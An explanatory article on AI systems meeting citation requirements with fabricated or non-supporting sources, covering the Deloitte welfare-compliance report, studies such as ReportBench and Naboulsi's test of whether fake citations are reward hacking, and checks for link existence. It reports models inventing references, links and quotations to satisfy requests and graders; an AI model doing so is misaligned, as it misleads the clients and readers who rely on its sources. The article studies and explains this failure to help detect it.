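# Citation requirements met with fabricated or non-supporting sources in AI research reports

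## What a citation requirement asks for and how a report can meet it in form only

A citation requirement is an instruction or condition of acceptance that a report cite sources for its claims. People who commission reports from AI systems usually set one so that readers can check claims they doubt. A report can meet the wording of the requirement and still give readers nothing to check. Lawyers have done this by citing invented precedents in court filings. An unusually well-documented case in commissioned research comes from Australia, where the client's emails are now public.

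### The Deloitte report

Australia pays unemployment benefits on condition that recipients look for work and attend appointments. When someone does not, a largely automated system called the Targeted Compliance Framework suspends payments and adds demerit points. In December 2024 the employment department hired Deloitte, the consulting firm, to check whether the system was working as intended. *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025) describes a six-month examination of the system against policy and business rules. Deloitte charged A$440,000 and delivered a 237-page final report dated 4 July 2025, which the department published online.

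A Deloitte report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney, with a book on Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the same university, had never heard of the book. He told the Associated Press (2025) that it was either an AI hallucination (material made up by a model) or "the world's best kept secret". He found up to 20 errors in the report and took them to the press.

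On 22 August a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of the doubtful references, which the department later released under freedom-of-information law. Crawford had confirmed that two books attributed to her did not exist. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams, complete with volume, issue and page numbers, also seemed not to exist. Five days later the journalist raised a quotation that Deloitte had attributed to a Federal Court judge, about who must prove a welfare debt. Deloitte cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of her orders in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on the automated debt scheme known as robo-debt, but the orders have no such paragraphs and do not contain the quotation. Rudge thought this more serious than the books, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

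The client had looked at the footnotes before accepting the report. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte twelve corrections, which she described as initial formatting issues. They appear in a second release from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Three were for links that led to a "page not found" error, six for links with a stray space in the address, and three for page numbers. One of the stray spaces had broken a link to the department's own published statistics, which were a good source. The invented Crawford book appears in six footnotes of the delivered report, but its citations had no link and the official did not comment on them. The book also appears in Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a shorter companion document, as the first example of the academic literature that the team had reviewed.

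In its draft reply to the journalist, Deloitte blamed a few titles that "did not fully match the corresponding sources". It was franker in its letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance released. At the end of the project, staff had given AI tools the source list and the draft citations, and prompted them to complete the citations in line with a style guide. They had also used the tools to shorten a summary of the Amato case. The citations came back in the right style, but the output contained errors, and staff caught some of them in review.

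The last payment under the contract depended on the report meeting "professional quality standards", and on 8 September the department asked for that payment back. It was A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the fee. According to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the finance department had learned of the errors from the press. A corrected version went online in early October. Tadros and Karp (2025) noted in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that it removed more than a dozen references and footnotes but left the recommendations unchanged. On 14 October Deloitte (2025) apologised and conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

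Deloitte sent the department a table of replacement citations on 22 August. In all six footnotes that cited the invented Crawford book, it substituted the same real book chapter, which Crawford co-wrote. The invented citations had all included page numbers, such as 47–9 and 112–15, but the replacement has none. Deloitte also replaced Adams's non-existent article on social security with a real article about the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office. *Deloitte AI Scandal* (Karp, 2025) reported new citation errors in the corrected version, and that two academics doubted their newly cited work had much to do with welfare compliance. The department replaced the report a second time in February 2026.

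None of this proves the recommendations wrong. Deloitte also drew on interviews, departmental records and an analysis of the system's code, and the department stood by the report's substance. Rudge distrusted the recommendations because Deloitte had separately used AI in the code analysis, a use the department had approved. Deloitte first said that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list, but by late September it had also rewritten the summary of Amato in the body of the report.

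Similar complaints against Deloitte have followed. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described fake studies attributed to real researchers in a health report for a Canadian province. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that Western Australia was seeking a refund for a report on universities.

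### What a citation is made of

In the Australian case, people ran the project and gave AI the references to tidy. A deep research tool is an AI system that does the whole job. It searches the web over many steps, reads what it finds, decides what to look for next and writes a long report with citations, in minutes where a person might need days. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected reports from OpenAI's and Google's tools in July 2025 and found an average of 88 cited statements in OpenAI's reports and 96 in Google's. With that many citations, a client is tempted to look them over without opening the sources.

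Clients usually ask for sources in an acceptance criterion or a rubric. An acceptance criterion is a condition the work must meet before the client accepts or pays for it, and it may be as vague as "professional quality standards." A rubric is a list of criteria that a person or a model uses to score the work. A typical rubric line is "Every factual claim has a citation," which a grader can score without opening any of the sources.

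A citation has four parts: a claim, a pointer, a source and a passage in that source. In the Amato example, the claim was that a judge had put the burden of proving a debt on the decision-maker. The pointer was the case name with paragraph numbers 25 and 26, and the report also gave a case number elsewhere. The source was the set of orders Justice Jennifer Davies made on 27 November 2019, and the passage should have been those two paragraphs. Only the claim and the pointer are in the report, so a reader has to check the court's records to learn that the paragraphs do not exist and that the case number belongs to an unrelated migration case.

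Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Autonomous Research Agents* that an AI system can write an entire research paper that rests on a hallucinated citation, so what matters is whether anyone can verify the paper's claims.

### Three ways to meet the requirement in form only

A fabricated source is a cited work, case or web address that never existed. Li and colleagues had several AI systems write reports on 100 research questions derived from published survey papers, then examined some of the failures by hand. In one report, Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a search engine and a page reader, wrote that operators commonly use cameras inside buses and trains to count passengers. As an example, it described a system that estimated the number of people on a bus from video frames with high accuracy, and it linked to a page on ResearchGate, a site where researchers post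 papers. The address had the site's usual form, a number followed by the words of a title, but it led nowhere, and Li and colleagues concluded that the model had invented it. The general claim about cameras may well be true, but there is no evidence for the system or its high accuracy.

A non-supporting source is real but does not contain or back up the claim. In another report, OpenAI's tool credited "Kulkarni" and others with a way of training a model to write database queries, in which the model earns a reward of 1 if its query returns the right answer and 0 if not. The cited paper exists and describes a reward scheme for that task, but Kulkarni is not one of its authors. Kulkarni published on the subject in a different paper, which the tool did not cite, and Li and colleagues guess that the model mixed up the two from its training data. This is a mild case. Someone who opened the cited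 paper would find the method and might accept the citation without checking the author names.

Deloitte's use of an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney is harder to judge. The citation gave the wrong title but the right journal issue. Deloitte cited the article in support of building the IT system from modular components, and the journalist objected that Carney argues against excessive conditions on benefits. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic". It said that Carney objects to rigid one-size-fits-all systems, and that modular software would leave more room for individual cases. That may be a reasonable argument, but it is Deloitte's, and a reader who sees Carney's name in the footnote will assume that Carney makes it.

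An inadequate secondary source is real and contains the claim, but is not enough to establish it. A secondary source reports what another source found or said, as a news story, blog post or review does, and many claims need nothing better. When department staff looked for the Amato case, they found a Senate committee report that refers to it. The report is enough to show that the case exists, but a reader who wants to verify the judge's words needs the orders themselves. Deloitte had also cited, in a single footnote, a Forbes contribution, a Straits Times forum item and a Business Times article, all saying that "digital first" need not mean "digital only". Such pages can show that people hold this view, but a claim that the approach works would need a study.

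How often each failure occurs depends heavily on the tool, but even for the best of the six systems in ReportBench, about a fifth of cited statements had no match in the source.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while failing its purpose. A model can do this without intending to. After a model has learned to predict text, post-training teaches it to follow instructions and give preferred answers, and this stage can favour reports that look well sourced if nobody opens the sources.

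### The order of the checks

The checks have a natural order, because nobody can compare a claim with a passage in a book that does not exist.

1. The format-level check covers a citation's presence and form, without any reading of the source. Does each claim that needs a citation have one, and is it complete? The department's list of 1 July was mostly this, with some clicking on links. It leaves untested whether anything stands behind the pointer.

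2. The existence check asks whether the cited work or page is real and is the one named. After the journalist's enquiry the department went through the final report's 141 footnotes, marking entries "Accurate" or "Review required". Staff confirmed the invented works and also found slips in real ones, such as two authors with their first names swapped and an Ombudsman's report with the wrong number. Their table had a column for a link but none for the claim in the text, so a source could pass with nothing in it to back the sentence it was attached to.

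3. The support check asks whether the source bears out the claim. Somebody has to find the passage and compare the two, and as the Carney dispute suggests, this can take knowledge of the subject. It leaves untested whether the source is in a position to know. It also passes over every claim that has no citation.

4. The last check is whether the source is of the right kind for the claim. The department's staff passed the Forbes piece as accurate and queried only the dates on the two Singapore articles, because this was not what they were checking. Even a report that survives all four checks can be wrong, if the original study was wrong or if the writer left out better studies that disagree.

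Any of these checks can produce a false pass, where it accepts a bad citation, or a false fail, where it rejects a good one. Both happened with the July list, where the department's own statistics were flagged as a fault and the invented book was accepted. People often give the support check to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, and it makes both kinds of error too. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out each cited statement, find the closest passage on the linked page and compare the two.

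Two figures are commonly used to report the result. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that are supported by their citations. Suppose fifty claims in a report need a source, forty of them have one citation each, and thirty of those citations support their claims. Precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%. If the writer deletes the ten bad citations, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at 60%, so a client who scores only precision rewards a report for citing less.

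## Why asking a model for citations can produce false ones

Deloitte's staff gave AI tools draft citations to complete, and some of the completed citations were to sources that do not exist. The three common explanations for why models do this suggest different remedies.

The simplest explanation is that the model cannot retrieve the reference. Without a search tool, a language model writes references from what it learned in training. A famous paper's title may appear thousands of times in the training data and an obscure paper's only once or twice. For the obscure paper, the model produces a reference in the usual format, with plausible authors, a journal and a year. If this is the full explanation, false citations should become more common as references get harder to recall, and larger models or better search should get rid of them.

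Another explanation is reward hacking during post-training. Developers train models on judgements about which of several answers is better, and if the judges never open the sources, an invented citation earns as much credit as a real one. A larger model might learn to add false citations just as readily, so preventing this would require checking citations during training.

The model may also just be following the instruction, as post-training taught it to. When a user asks for two references and the model can't look anything up, it writes two things that look like references. This could happen even if training never rewarded a false citation, and the obvious remedy is to change the request.

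Inability is part of all three explanations, since a model that could look up the right reference would not need to invent one. They differ on why a model that lacks a reference writes one anyway instead of leaving the space blank or saying that it does not know.

### Changing only the prompt

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to tell these explanations apart. He works on AI at the company Sparq, paid for the study himself, and registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

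He put together 900 questions, a third of them about US federal court cases, a third about scientific papers and a third about medicine. Each field has 100 questions of each of three kinds:

- Known-real questions call for a source that exists and is easy to find, such as a Supreme Court decision that at least 100 later documents cite.
- Obscure-but-real questions call for a source that exists but that fewer than 50 others cite.
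- Unanswerable questions have no correct source. Naboulsi searched four databases for anything with a similar title and threw out every candidate question that had a close match.

He put the questions to twelve open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. The three families are Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family includes a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and three versions saved at successive stages of post-training. He needed the base models for comparison, and companies with closed models do not offer them.

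Each model answered every question under four prompts. One was the question alone. Another added a request for at least two academic citations in a standard format. A third added that if the model was not certain a source existed, it should say so plainly and not guess. The last asked for a thorough answer of at least three paragraphs and did not mention sources. The models produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations, which Naboulsi checked against bibliographic and legal databases and then with an LLM judge that could search the web. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricating if at least one of its citations was fabricated, and as clean if it had no citations.

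In the post-trained models, asking for citations raised the share of answers with fabricated sources from 34% to 74%. These estimates come from a statistical model that weights each kind of question equally; the raw shares are 40% and 69%. The estimates also include a correction, because Naboulsi discovered late in the study that his database lookups had counted many fake sources as real. Without the correction, the rise is from 32% to 57%, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

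A longer answer has more room for citations, so the three-paragraph prompt tested whether length explained the rise. The share of answers with fabrications was 34% for the bare question, 45% for the three-paragraph prompt and 74% for the request for citations. Length therefore accounts for some of the increase, but the share was 28 points higher when the prompt asked for citations than when it asked for a long answer. Without the correction, the difference is 13 points.

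The base models moved the other way, from 9% to under 1%. They mostly stopped citing altogether when the prompt mentioned citations. This is not evidence of caution, because base models continue text and do not reliably follow instructions. Naboulsi notes that they often repeat the prompt. The OLMo 2 base model gave a citation in 5% of its answers across all four prompts, compared with 76% for the finished version.

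The raw shares for each kind of question, with base and post-trained models pooled, show where the request does its damage:

| Kind of question | Question alone | With request for citations | With permission to be unsure | With request for a long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-real | 16% | 45% | 11% | 14% |
| Obscure-but-real | 29% | 51% | 8% | 30% |
| Unanswerable | 55% | 61% | 14% | 68% |

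The first column fits the inability explanation, since fabrication increases as the source gets harder to recall. But inability alone cannot explain the second column, because the models and questions are the same and only the wording has changed. The biggest jump is on the known-real questions, where a good source exists and the models are most likely to have learned it. One possible reason is that Naboulsi asked for at least two citations. A model that recalls the one famous paper still has to supply another, and a single fake counts against the answer.

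The result on length did not hold for the unanswerable questions, where asking for a long answer produced more fabrication than asking for citations (68% against 61%). Naboulsi mentions this but draws no conclusion from it, because the figures mix base and post-trained models.

A good part of the effect comes from the number of citations. Across all the models, asking for citations raised the average number per answer from 0.87 to 1.48, while the share of answers with any citation stayed at about two-thirds. If a model invents 40% of its citations and the errors are independent, an answer with one citation has a 40% chance of containing a fake, and an answer with two has a 64% chance. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the difference between post-trained and base models in how they responded to the request became much smaller. In his larger sample of fifteen models, it fell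 from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 means no difference. He warns that this adjustment doesn't cleanly divide the effect, because the request itself leads models to write more citations.

Naboulsi says the effect holds in all three fields, but his main statistical model assumes that the request works in much the same way in each. The raw shares are better evidence, and they rose unevenly. Fabrication went from 39% to 48% on scientific questions, from 44% to 54% on medical questions and from 18% to 54% on legal questions. Part of the legal increase comes from the models giving more citations there, and part from legal citations that nobody could verify, which he did not count as fabricated. His wording may also have contributed, because he asked for "academic citations" with authors, a title and a venue even when the question was about a court case, a format that suits law poorly.

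Giving models permission to be unsure reduced fabrication on every kind of question, most of all on the unanswerable ones, where it fell from 55% to 14%. The share of answers with any citation also fell, from 68% to 32%, and some of the missing citations may have been good ones. Some models responded much more strongly than others. The prompt did not also request citations, so Naboulsi's results don't show how models would behave if a client wanted sources and also told them not to guess.

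### What post-training changes

By comparing the four versions of each model, Naboulsi could see at what stage fabrication appears. In OLMo 2, 3% of the base model's answers contained a fabricated citation, over all questions and prompts. This rose to 34% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and to 49% after preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers where a grader preferred one. It stayed at 49% in the finished version. The Tülu models show the same pattern, with the small one ending at 53%. The large one, almost nine times the size, fabricated somewhat less, which fits the inability explanation, but 41% of its answers still contained a fabricated citation.

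The reward explanation doesn't fit the timing well, because most of the rise comes during supervised fine-tuning, when the model's own attempts aren't scored and there is no reward to hack. Imitation of well-referenced examples, or a new readiness to follow instructions, explains that step more easily. Graders' tastes could still have had an influence if the people who chose the example answers liked the look of references. Rewarding unchecked citations could have contributed directly to the smaller rise during preference optimisation.

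Naboulsi tested the reward explanation differently. A model that cannot recall an obscure source is in much the same position as one facing a question that has no source, so if inability were the only cause of fabrication, models should behave similarly in both cases. He predicted that if training had encouraged fabrication, the rise from base model to finished model would be steepest on the obscure-but-real questions, where a model most plausibly takes a source to exist and has the most incentive to invent one. Fabrication on those questions rose from 5% to 57%, but it rose to a similar degree on the known-real questions, and the difference between the two increases was small enough to be chance.

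His sample was too small to settle much. He had registered a plan for 23 models and ran twelve, which gave him a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he expected. He noticed the shortfall only after he had the null result. He then committed to adding exactly three more of the planned models, whatever they showed, which raised the chance to 83%. With fifteen models, the predicted pattern was still missing, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

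It is also unclear why the reward explanation should require this pattern. A grader who does not open sources would credit an invented citation on any question, even one that a famous paper answers. Post-training would then raise fabrication on all kinds of questions, which is what Naboulsi found. His result counts against the idea that models have learned to fabricate selectively when a question is hard, but it is much weaker evidence on whether careless grading made them fabricate in general.

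Asking for citations reduced fabrication in the three original base models, but raised it from 48% to 72% in one of the added models, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, much as it did in the post-trained models. Naboulsi does not know why. Developers decide which models to call "base", and a model with that label may already have learned from text that resembles a helpful assistant's answers. The main result did not depend on this exception. Across the fifteen models, asking for citations raised fabrication in the post-trained ones from 35% to 75%.

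Naboulsi also recorded the internal activations of one model, the small Tülu, while it wrote citations, and trained a simple classifier on them to separate fabricated citations from real ones. On citations from questions the classifier had not seen, it scored 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements did no better than guessing on citations. The model's processing therefore differs between real and fabricated citations, and the difficulty of the question does not seem to explain the difference. Naboulsi does not claim that the model knows a citation is fabricated. The finding suggests that a system might one day flag doubtful citations while writing them, though he tested only detection.

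His answer to the question in his title is "possibly, but not proven." The models' behavior is consistent with reward hacking, but also with obedience in models that could not look anything up. The three-paragraph prompt rules out length as the main cause, but not obedience. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train copies of the same model with different rewards, for instance rewarding one for including citations and another only for citations that exist.

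Naboulsi tested models with 8 billion to 72 billion parameters, far from the strongest available in late 2026, and no closed models. They answered from memory, without search. A deep research tool can retrieve real pages and has less need to invent sources, so a demand for more citations may instead lead it to cite real pages for claims they do not support. Naboulsi has no data on that. His planned category for real works cited for the wrong claim came out empty because he instructed the LLM judge not to assess whether the claim was supported. He also did all the hand-checking himself. He regards the exact rates as rough but the differences between prompts and between versions as solid, which seems fair given how much the correction moved the rates.

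### Demanding an exact number of references

Clients often ask for a fixed number of sources. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of request in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, using GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weights model from OpenAI, again without search. A strict prompt required exactly three numbered DOIs, the permanent codes that identify published papers, and banned hedging and citations to Wikipedia or arXiv preprints. A lenient prompt let the model give up to three DOIs, or say that it was uncertain and give none. They ran each prompt 20 times at medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons before answering, and 20 times at high.

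The strict prompt produced exactly three DOIs in 7 of 20 runs at the medium setting and 5 of 20 at the high setting, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few runs. In all the other runs, the model broke the prompt's rules by giving no DOIs and expressing uncertainty. Under the lenient prompt, it gave none in about three-quarters of runs. The strict demand therefore did little to increase citing by this model, which differs from the result for Naboulsi's post-trained models.

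Ahmed and colleagues treat the hedged answers as failures and describe both patterns as gaming the specification. But for a model that cannot look anything up, saying that it is unsure may be the most useful response, and the strict prompt made that the wrong answer. The twelve runs that complied are more worrying. The researchers' software checked only that each code had the form of a DOI, without looking any up, so all twelve passed, and nobody knows how many of the 36 DOIs belong to real papers. A client who counts references is also checking only their form.

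Ahmed and colleagues scored every answer to the lenient prompt as correct, including the roughly three-quarters that cited nothing. A citation requirement that accepts "I am not sure" therefore needs a separate way to check whether the writer looked for a source.

### Graders who do not open the sources

The reward explanation depends on graders preferring answers with more citations, whatever the sources contain. To show that this could happen, Naboulsi built an artificial grader that scored answers only on the number of citations, whether they followed a standard format, and whether the author and journal names looked plausible. It had no information about whether any source existed. He trained it on 14,400 answers from the Tülu models, half of them from post-trained versions, and then tested it on 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers. It scored the post-trained model's answer higher than the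 base model's in 86% of pairs.

Almost all of that preference came from the number of citations. When Naboulsi kept only the 904 pairs in which both answers had equally many citations, the grader tied on 856 of them and its preference for the finished model fell to 52%. The finished model cites far more often than the base model, so a grader that rewards citations was bound to favour it. This shows that a careless grader could reward a model that fabricates, but studies of real graders have produced conflicting results on whether they behave this way.

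The most direct evidence that users prefer answers with more citations comes from Search Arena, a public website where users put a question to two anonymous AI systems with web search and vote for the better answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes from people in 136 countries over seven weeks in spring 2025. They estimated how features of an answer were linked to winning, after adjusting for each system's general strength. Longer answers and answers with more citations won more often. The link with citations was strongest for questions that called for analysis, and there was no clear link for practical how-to questions.

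To test whether the quality of citations affected which answers users preferred, Miroyan and colleagues took about 780 conversations, downloaded the cited pages and had a language model label whether each page supported the claim it was cited for, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. Users tended to prefer answers with more supporting citations (coefficient 0.29), and the effect of irrelevant citations was nearly the same (0.27). Contradicting citations had no clear effect. The researchers concluded that the mere presence of citations may sway users.

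That is a reasonable worry, but the evidence for it has weak points. The analysis is correlational, as the researchers say. Longer answers make more claims and so tend to have more citations of every kind, and the researchers do not say that they controlled for length when estimating these two figures. The citations they labeled "irrelevant" included some invented connections, but also loosely related pages and claims that went slightly beyond what the page said. A user who opened one of those pages might not have minded. The votes also did not measure correctness. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, where guessing would give 50%.

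Researchers show a different preference when they vote on answers about their own literature. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a similar website for scientific questions, with voters from the natural sciences, healthcare, engineering, the humanities and the social sciences. It gives two models the same 30 passages from published papers, and each writes an answer with citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these votes, keeping only pairs in which both answers had citations and one of them won. The analysis controlled for the length of the answers and for how much of one answer's content the other also covered.

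Voters preferred answers with fewer citations. An answer was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win when its lead over the competing answer in number of citations was one standard deviation larger. It was 1.8 points more likely to win for a one-standard-deviation increase in how widely it spread its citations across papers. These effects are small, but they had the same direction in a second collection of 169 comparisons judged by annotators with PhDs. Those annotators also marked down answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list, which a reader can notice without opening any source.

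Hou and colleagues then gave the same pairs to four language models acting as judges, which saw only the text of the answers. Developers often use such judges instead of people to collect preferences for training. On the SciArena pairs, all four favoured variety more strongly than the researchers did. Skywork, the only one trained specifically to grade answers, was 12.8 points less likely to choose the answer with more citations for the same increase in the lead, and Llama was 2.1 points less likely. Gemma and Qwen showed no clear preference on the number of citations. Unlike Naboulsi's artificial grader, none of the four rewarded sheer quantity, which weakens the idea that a typical automated judge pushes models towards citing more. Such judges are also imperfect substitutes for experts, since the best one Zhao and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the researchers' votes only 65%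 of the time.

The two websites may disagree partly because the studies counted different things. Miroyan and colleagues say they counted cited sources, which is close to what Hou and colleagues call variety, and both sets of voters liked that. The researchers disliked additional citations when length and variety were equal. These mostly repeat references to papers the answer has already cited, and they clutter the text.

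The systems on the two websites also got their sources differently. In Search Arena, each system did its own searching, so an answer with more citations often had more research behind it, and users may have been responding to the extra research. Controlling for each system's overall strength does not rule this out, because the same system finds more on some questions than on others. In SciArena, both models started from the same 30 passages, so an extra citation did not mean the model had done more research.

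The voters also differed. A researcher who knows a field can recognise its papers and has a sense of which ones support a given claim. The SciArena voters had access to the sources, although Hou and colleagues do not say how often they opened them. Someone asking a public website to compare laptops has less to go on, and a row of links may be the only visible sign that the answer was prepared with care. Most clients who commission a research report outside their own expertise are more like the person comparing laptops than the researcher.

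## Checking that a cited source exists

Checking that a cited source exists takes patience more than expertise. A client who knows nothing about welfare law can still find out whether a book on the subject exists. People often automate the check because it needs so little expertise. Programs are fast, but they accept some invented sources and reject some real ones. The reasons are easier to see after following the steps a careful person would take.

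### From the link to the index

If the citation has a link, the check starts there. If the page loads, the checker still has to confirm that it is the cited page. A 404 error means the server has no page at that address. A 403 error means the server refused the request, which publishers' sites often do to automated visitors. Because a 403 doesn't show whether the page exists, a person should then try the link in an ordinary browser.

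If the link is dead, a reader can look for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A copy shows that the page once existed, and the reader can check the claim against it. If there is no copy, the AI may have invented the address, or the archive may have missed the page.

Many citations have no link, and a working link can lead to the wrong work. The checker therefore looks for the title in an index of publications and compares the citation's authors, year, journal and identifier with the index entry. Crossref lists works with DOIs, PubMed covers medicine, CourtListener covers US court decisions, and OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar cover most academic fields.

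Comparing every field is tedious, but false references often contain true details, so someone who stops at a familiar author's name can be fooled. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned papers from NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious AI conferences. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists a 2014 article attributed to Claudia Goldin on occupational choices and the gender wage gap. Goldin is a famous economist and the journal is real. The volume and page numbers lead to a real but unrelated article, and Goldin has published nothing under the cited title.

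A work missing from every index may still be real, because indexes leave out many reports, book chapters and older works. The checker can then try a general web search, a library catalogue or the journal's own contents page. As a last resort, the checker can ask the supposed author, which is how the journalist settled whether the books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford in the Deloitte report existed.

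### When a wrong detail makes a source fictitious

People also make mistakes in references, such as misspelling names, leaving out an author, or giving the preprint's year for a paper that later came out in a journal. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, compared references in computing education papers with the records of the publisher ACM, and examined by hand 828 whose authors did not seem to match. In 229, the printed paper was right and the mistake was in ACM's data. Another 188 were acceptable variants, and 225 had an error in the author list, usually a missing name.

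Researchers draw the line between an error and a fabrication in different places. Naboulsi counts a real work cited with the wrong year or venue as real, but counts a reference that pairs a real title with another work's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counts only nonexistent works and substantially wrong author lists as fabrications. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It counts a citation as fake if the title, authors, venue, year or identifier doesn't match, though it allows for different ways of writing a name and for details that change when a preprint is published. GPTZero counts mistakes that AI models often make and people rarely do, such as guessing a first name from an initial or paraphrasing a title, but not misspellings or dead links.

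These rules can give different results for the same reference. One item on GPTZero's list gives the right title, conference and year for a paper on making language models run faster, but the only correct part of its author list is one surname. GPTZero's rule counts this as a hallucinated citation, even though a reader could quickly find the paper and check the claim against it.

A client mainly needs to know whether the citation identifies one real work. If it does, any wrong details are errors to correct. If it identifies nothing, or mixes parts of several works so that nobody can tell which one the writer meant, the source is fictitious. Even when the work is real, a mostly wrong author list is more worrying than a wrong year because it suggests that a model wrote the reference from memory. Citations with that error should be among the first to be checked for support.

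### How many links lead nowhere

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, automated the first two steps. They used existing AI-written reports for the 100 Chinese and English research tasks in DRBench. They analysed ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including two deep research tools and eight search-augmented models, which run a web search and then answer. A program requested every link and counted it as dead if the server did not respond or returned an error other than a 403 refusal. It then looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine. Rao and colleagues call a dead link with no saved copy "hallucinated".

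Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links were dead, and 3% to 13% were dead and had never been archived. Google's deep research tool, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rates of both. Two Claude models had the lowest rates of dead, unarchived links, at about 3%. None of the dead links from four OpenAI search models had an archived copy, so all of them appear to be fabricated, though each of these models supplied only about 300 to 400 links.

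Of the links from the two deep research tools, 10.7% were dead and had no archived copy, compared with 4.8% for the search-augmented models. But Google's tool supplied nearly three-quarters of the deep research links. The rate for OpenAI's deep research tool was 3.5%, lower than for any of the Google or OpenAI search models. About 10% of its links were dead, but two-thirds of those had an archived copy, so most of the dead links had pointed to real pages that later vanished. Rao and colleagues suspect that this tool cites only pages it has visited, while a tool that writes over many steps may blend several addresses into a plausible new one. They could not inspect either system to confirm this.

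The abstract gives 53,090 links for the ten systems, but the counts in the paper's table add up to 23,269. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems in DRBench. Rao and colleagues excluded 13 of these, including three that they suspected had not really searched the web because all their links counted as hallucinated. The range of 3% to 13% therefore covers ten systems with usable data, all from 2025 or earlier.

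Rao and colleagues call their rates of hallucinated links a lower bound, but this is doubtful. If a real page disappears and the archive never saved it, their method counts its link as hallucinated, so gaps in the archive raise the rate. They concede in an appendix that this can happen.

Other choices push the rate down. They left out 403 refusals partly because a recheck of a sample of such links from their other dataset, using a real browser, found only 0.3% dead. But 84% of the links in that sample led to a paywall or a block, and a site may show the same block whether or not the page exists. ResearchGate is among the sites that most often refuse automated visitors, so this method could have missed the invented ResearchGate address that Li and colleagues found in a Gemini report. The rates are therefore rough estimates that could be too high or too low.

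A long list of links doesn't show that a report's sources were checked. Google's deep research tool gave 113 links per report and had the highest rate of dead ones. Rao and colleagues also ran three newer models on ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. GPT-5.1 returned 46 links per question, of which 8.5% were dead, and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 11, of which 4.2% were dead. They infer that reliability may fall as the number of links rises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this pattern less well, with 28 links per question and the highest share of dead ones, 9.4%. Rao and colleagues took these links from the search tools' records, so some may be pages that a model found but did not cite.

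The share of dead links also varied by subject, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology across the three models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine.

### Giving the model a link checker

A tool can check its own links before the client sees them. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program called urlhealth, which sorts links into live, dead with a saved copy, probably invented, and unknown. Three models used it to check and replace links over several rounds while answering 435 of the ExpertQA questions. By their main figures, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

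These figures somewhat understate the share of bad links. For GPT-5.1, the 0.6% leaves out another 1.8% of links that the program classed as probably invented, so at least 2.4% were bad. The program also could not classify 10% to 20% of each model's links, because of paywalls, blocks and slow servers. When Rao and colleagues tried a sample of such links from the earlier run in a real browser, 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to each model's figure. The improvement is still large, but it depends on the model. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, over as many as 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

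Rao and colleagues did not test whether the replacement links supported the claims. Their program requests a page from the server but doesn't read it. A model told that its link is dead might find the right source or substitute any live page on the same subject, and both count as a success. Used alone, a link checker could lead models to replace fabricated sources, which are fairly easy to catch, with non-supporting ones, which somebody has to read to catch.

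### How existence checks go wrong

Naboulsi tested the automated existence checks that his study of fabricated citations relied on. He labelled 50 citations by hand without seeing the software's verdicts. Lookups in Crossref, PubMed and similar databases matched 46% of his labels. A failed lookup can mean either that the work doesn't exist or that the database doesn't cover it. He then had an LLM judge with web search review the citations that the databases had not confirmed, and agreement rose to 96%.

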